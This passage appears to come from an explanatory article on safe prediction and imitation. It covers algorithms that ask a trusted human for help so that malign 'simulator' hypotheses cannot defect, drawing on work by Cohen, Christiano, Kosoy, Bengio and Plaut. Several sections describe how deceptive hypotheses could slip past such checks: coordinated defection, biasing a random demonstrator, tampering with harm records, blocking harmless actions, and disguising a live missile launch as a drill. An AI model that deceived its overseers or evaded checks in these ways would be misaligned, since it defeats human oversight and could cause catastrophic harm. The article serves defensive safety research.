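Cohen accepted the arithmetic but called the case "preposterous" as a description of the real world. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true model will have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the number of requests grows only with the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that letting the demonstrator choose the first several actions should quickly raise the true model's share of the weight if many hypotheses make wrong predictions early.

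But simulators would predict these early actions faithfully. Once the easily eliminated hypotheses are gone, the true hypothesis's share of the weight is about the inverse of the malign-to-true ratio, and Cohen expected the number of requests to be at most proportional to that ratio. He didn't think this was a serious problem, but Christiano did, since his estimate of the ratio was much higher. Christiano also wanted a theorem covering the easy phase, because the practical argument relies on it.

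The number of defectors matters more here than their combined weight. Cohen pointed out that one request for help is enough to stop a hypothesis with many times the truth's weight, because the answer eliminates it. Defectors that far outweigh the truth cause trouble when their weight is spread over very many programs, as it would be if Christiano is right about the variants padded with useless bits.

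Christiano then framed the problem as a contest in which a user who will tolerate a billion requests faces 2 billion competent defectors. Among the 2 billion best opportunities for a defection, at least one must have a chance of a request of at most one half, so the defectors can expect at least half the harm of the 2-billionth-best opportunity. Cohen objected that the defectors must commit first, and the imitator asks exactly when they disagree with the truth. A defector that understands this knows its lie will fail, and can only hope that others will use up the user's patience and that the user will then quietly raise α. Cohen preferred to judge the method by the long-run percentage of steps that need a request, which sets no fixed limit on requests.

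### Kosoy's margin

Kosoy, who had used a similar method in earlier work on agents that learn from an advisor, suggested an algorithm that avoids most requests if the simulators' total weight is small. She made some simplifying assumptions, including that there are only two possible answers, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis is deterministic. She also assumed that the user knows two numbers:

- ε (epsilon), an upper limit on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses;
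- δ (delta), a lower limit on the prior weight of the truth.

The predictor first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all surviving hypotheses agree, the predictor gives the answer with the larger total. Otherwise, it asks for help.

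The margin works because the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of at most ε. If 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead if they were removed. The predictor therefore gives the same answer it would have given without them, which Kosoy assumed is safe.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a request happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer roughly halves the weight. This can happen only about log2(1/ε) times. After that, the weight left is about ε, and since each hypothesis weighs at least δ, there are about ε/δ of them. Each further request eliminates at least one. The total number of requests is therefore around

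log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 2^(−25) and δ = 2^(−30), this gives 25 + 32 = 57. With the same δ, a predictor that asked at every disagreement might need about a billion requests.

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for deterministic people. For people who behave randomly, he expected about ε²/δ² requests. The table shows both estimates, with ε fixed at 2^(−25).

| Malign-to-true ratio, ε/δ | Requests if the person is deterministic | Christiano's estimate if the person behaves randomly |
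|---|---|---|
| 2^5 | 57 | about 1,000 |
| 2^20 | about a million | about 10^12 |
| 2^30 | about a billion | about 10^18 |
| 2^100 | about 10^30 | about 10^60 |

About a billion requests would take 34 years at one a second. So even with a deterministic person, it is hard to imagine the method working if the simulators' lead is much more than 30 bits, or about four typed characters, and it is hopeless if the lead is 100 bits.

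Kosoy calls methods like these confidence thresholds. They fail abruptly when the threshold is wrong. Suppose Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses an α of 2^(−30). If a single simulator hypothesis has 2^29 times the weight of the true hypothesis, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis and asks for help at the moment of defection. If it has 2^31 times the weight, the imitator drops the true hypothesis, detects no disagreement, and follows the simulator's false prediction. Lowering α to 2^(−130) would cover a lead of 100 bits, but it would also let in an enormous number of hypotheses that are merely wrong, each of which could trigger requests for help.

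Kosoy's algorithm depends on its estimates in the same way. If the user sets ε to 2^(−25) but the malign weight is 2^(−20), malign hypotheses that defect together can exceed the margin without triggering a request for help. If the user sets δ too high, the predictor discards the true hypothesis before it starts. Kosoy acknowledged that neither number is easy to determine, but expected any solution to need some parameters like these.

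### Random behavior and the safety of waiting

When the demonstrator behaves randomly, a defector can bias the imitator's actions without making an obviously false prediction. Suppose the demonstrator chooses A or B with equal probability, and the imitator keeps two hypotheses, the truth and a defector that gives A a probability of 40 percent and B 60 percent. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, which is 40 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time. The demonstrator splits those choices evenly, so overall A happens 45 percent of the time and B 55 percent, instead of 50 percent each.

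The defector has shifted the probabilities by five percentage points and loses an average of 0.029 bits per request. The imitator learns only from requests, which come once every ten steps, so the defector would take about 3,400 steps to lose 10 bits. Cohen expected that a defector facing a well-chosen α might settle for such small shifts. He was also wary of assuming that results for people who act deterministically carry over to people who act randomly. A sequence of asking probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum, whereas a sequence of zeros and ones that tends to zero contains only finitely many ones.

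Another difficulty is that the predictor has to do something while it waits for an answer. Kosoy assumed that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe, but said this assumption "can and should be questioned". For a driver in heavy traffic, a pause may be worse than a mediocre choice. Christiano worried about a correlated failure in which all the trustworthy AI systems stop to ask at once. Kosoy answered that people could start with a single AI project, which would work out how to organize the rest, so there would not be many systems waiting for instructions.

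The trusted source must also know the answer. A demonstrator can always supply the next action by taking it. But in the sealed-room case the source learns the answer only when the year is over, and for a forecast of humanity's conclusions after long reflection it never does. For such queries, the method can avoid giving a false answer only by giving no answer.

Kosoy criticized her own assumption that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe. A series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different, harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator. Another commenter raised attacks that use the physical side effects of running a hypothesis rather than the predictor's answers, and thought the best defense was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process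 data without decrypting it.

Running many hypotheses at once also takes a lot of computation. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms, such as those that train neural networks, to run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's method could then multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy replied that good algorithms can probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, since a malign hypothesis must itself consider two, its own world and the one it is attacking.

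One reader doubted that a collection of trained neural networks could replace the kept hypotheses. Networks trained in similar ways may share the same errors, and then their predictions would not differ at the crucial moment. Cohen agreed and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

### Checking actions for possible harm

Later work applies the same idea to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could go against that member. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the danger, the true danger can't exceed that estimate.

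Their guardrail selects plausible theories with the same α rule as the imitator and blocks an action if any of them puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand and α is below one in 100,000, then with at least 99 percent probability the highest estimate of harm among those theories is never below the true probability. The theorem allows observations to depend on the whole past, so it covers hypotheses that change their behavior at a chosen moment. The paper also gives a stronger result for data drawn independently from one fixed source, where the truth eventually has the largest posterior weight. That result would not cover a simulator hypothesis, because a program that predicts accurately until step T and falsely afterward is not a fixed source.

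Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions and unknown rewards, in which any reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. When α was close to one, the guardrail blocked little and the agent often died. When α was close to zero, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average. The game had no deceptive theories, which would make the average a much worse guide.

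Even if simulators can't get a harmful action approved, they can still get harmless actions blocked. The paper acknowledges that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data arrives. If the guardrail blocks an action because of such a theory, nobody takes the action, so no observation counts against the theory. Simulators could use this to block any action they disliked, much as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps an agent from trying anything new. The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help.

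The guardrail also needs records of which past events were harmful. As long as those records are accurate, a true theory about when harm occurs makes the same predictions as a theory about when somebody records harm, so the ratio of their shares stays the same. If someone tampers with the records, the theory about recording fits the data better, and the true theory loses share. The proposed safeguard is to set α low enough to keep both theories until the first tampering attempt. The guardrail can then block that attempt if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm.

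### Learning from a mentor without a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no prior over hypotheses in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. It never observes the chances, so it can learn only from the mentor.

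They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if its requests for help become a vanishing fraction of its steps. Suppose that inputs fall at random between 0 and 1 over a million steps. The range has 10,000 sections, each with its own right action, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in any other. An agent that asks 100 times learns about at most 100 sections and has to guess in the rest. Even if a wrong action adds only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, half a million wrong guesses leave the agent with about four chances in a million of avoiding one, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

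The agent can do much better under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich, as measured by its VC or Littlestone dimension. The second is local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor took on a similar input is nearly as safe on the present one. The agent keeps weights on the policies in the class and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help when the present input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action. Updating the weights limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help on distant inputs limits the harm each mistake can do.

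Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps T grows, both the extra chance of catastrophe and the fraction of steps with a request for help tend to zero. The requests can still be numerous, especially when it takes many numbers to describe an input. With one number, the upper limit on requests grows as T^(5/6), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 1 percent of the steps when T is a trillion. With ten numbers, it grows as T^(41/42), which is about half of the steps for the same T.

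A defector in this setting would attack local generalization. Suppose an operator has approved a test rocket launch in a thousand drills, and the next request looks like another drill but concerns a live missile. If the agent's description of the input hardly differs from the drills, it treats the input as familiar and doesn't ask for help. If the description includes the missile's status, and the distance measure gives that enough weight, the agent finds the input unfamiliar and asks. The agent doesn't need to know which features make similar inputs similarly safe, but the distance measure has to reflect them. Simulators in Solomonoff's mixture would look for decisions where it doesn't. The mixture also violates the assumption about the hypothesis class, because its hypotheses can match any finite pattern of answers.

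Some substitute for local generalization seems necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even under otherwise favorable conditions. They mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative, though they avoided it because it is so hard to compute.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The agent again follows its ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. The paper assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed in advance and that the mentor reports what this policy recommends for the current state. Simulators could break this assumption by influencing the mentor before the decisive query. The agent would then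 ask at the right moment but receive the answer the simulators wanted.
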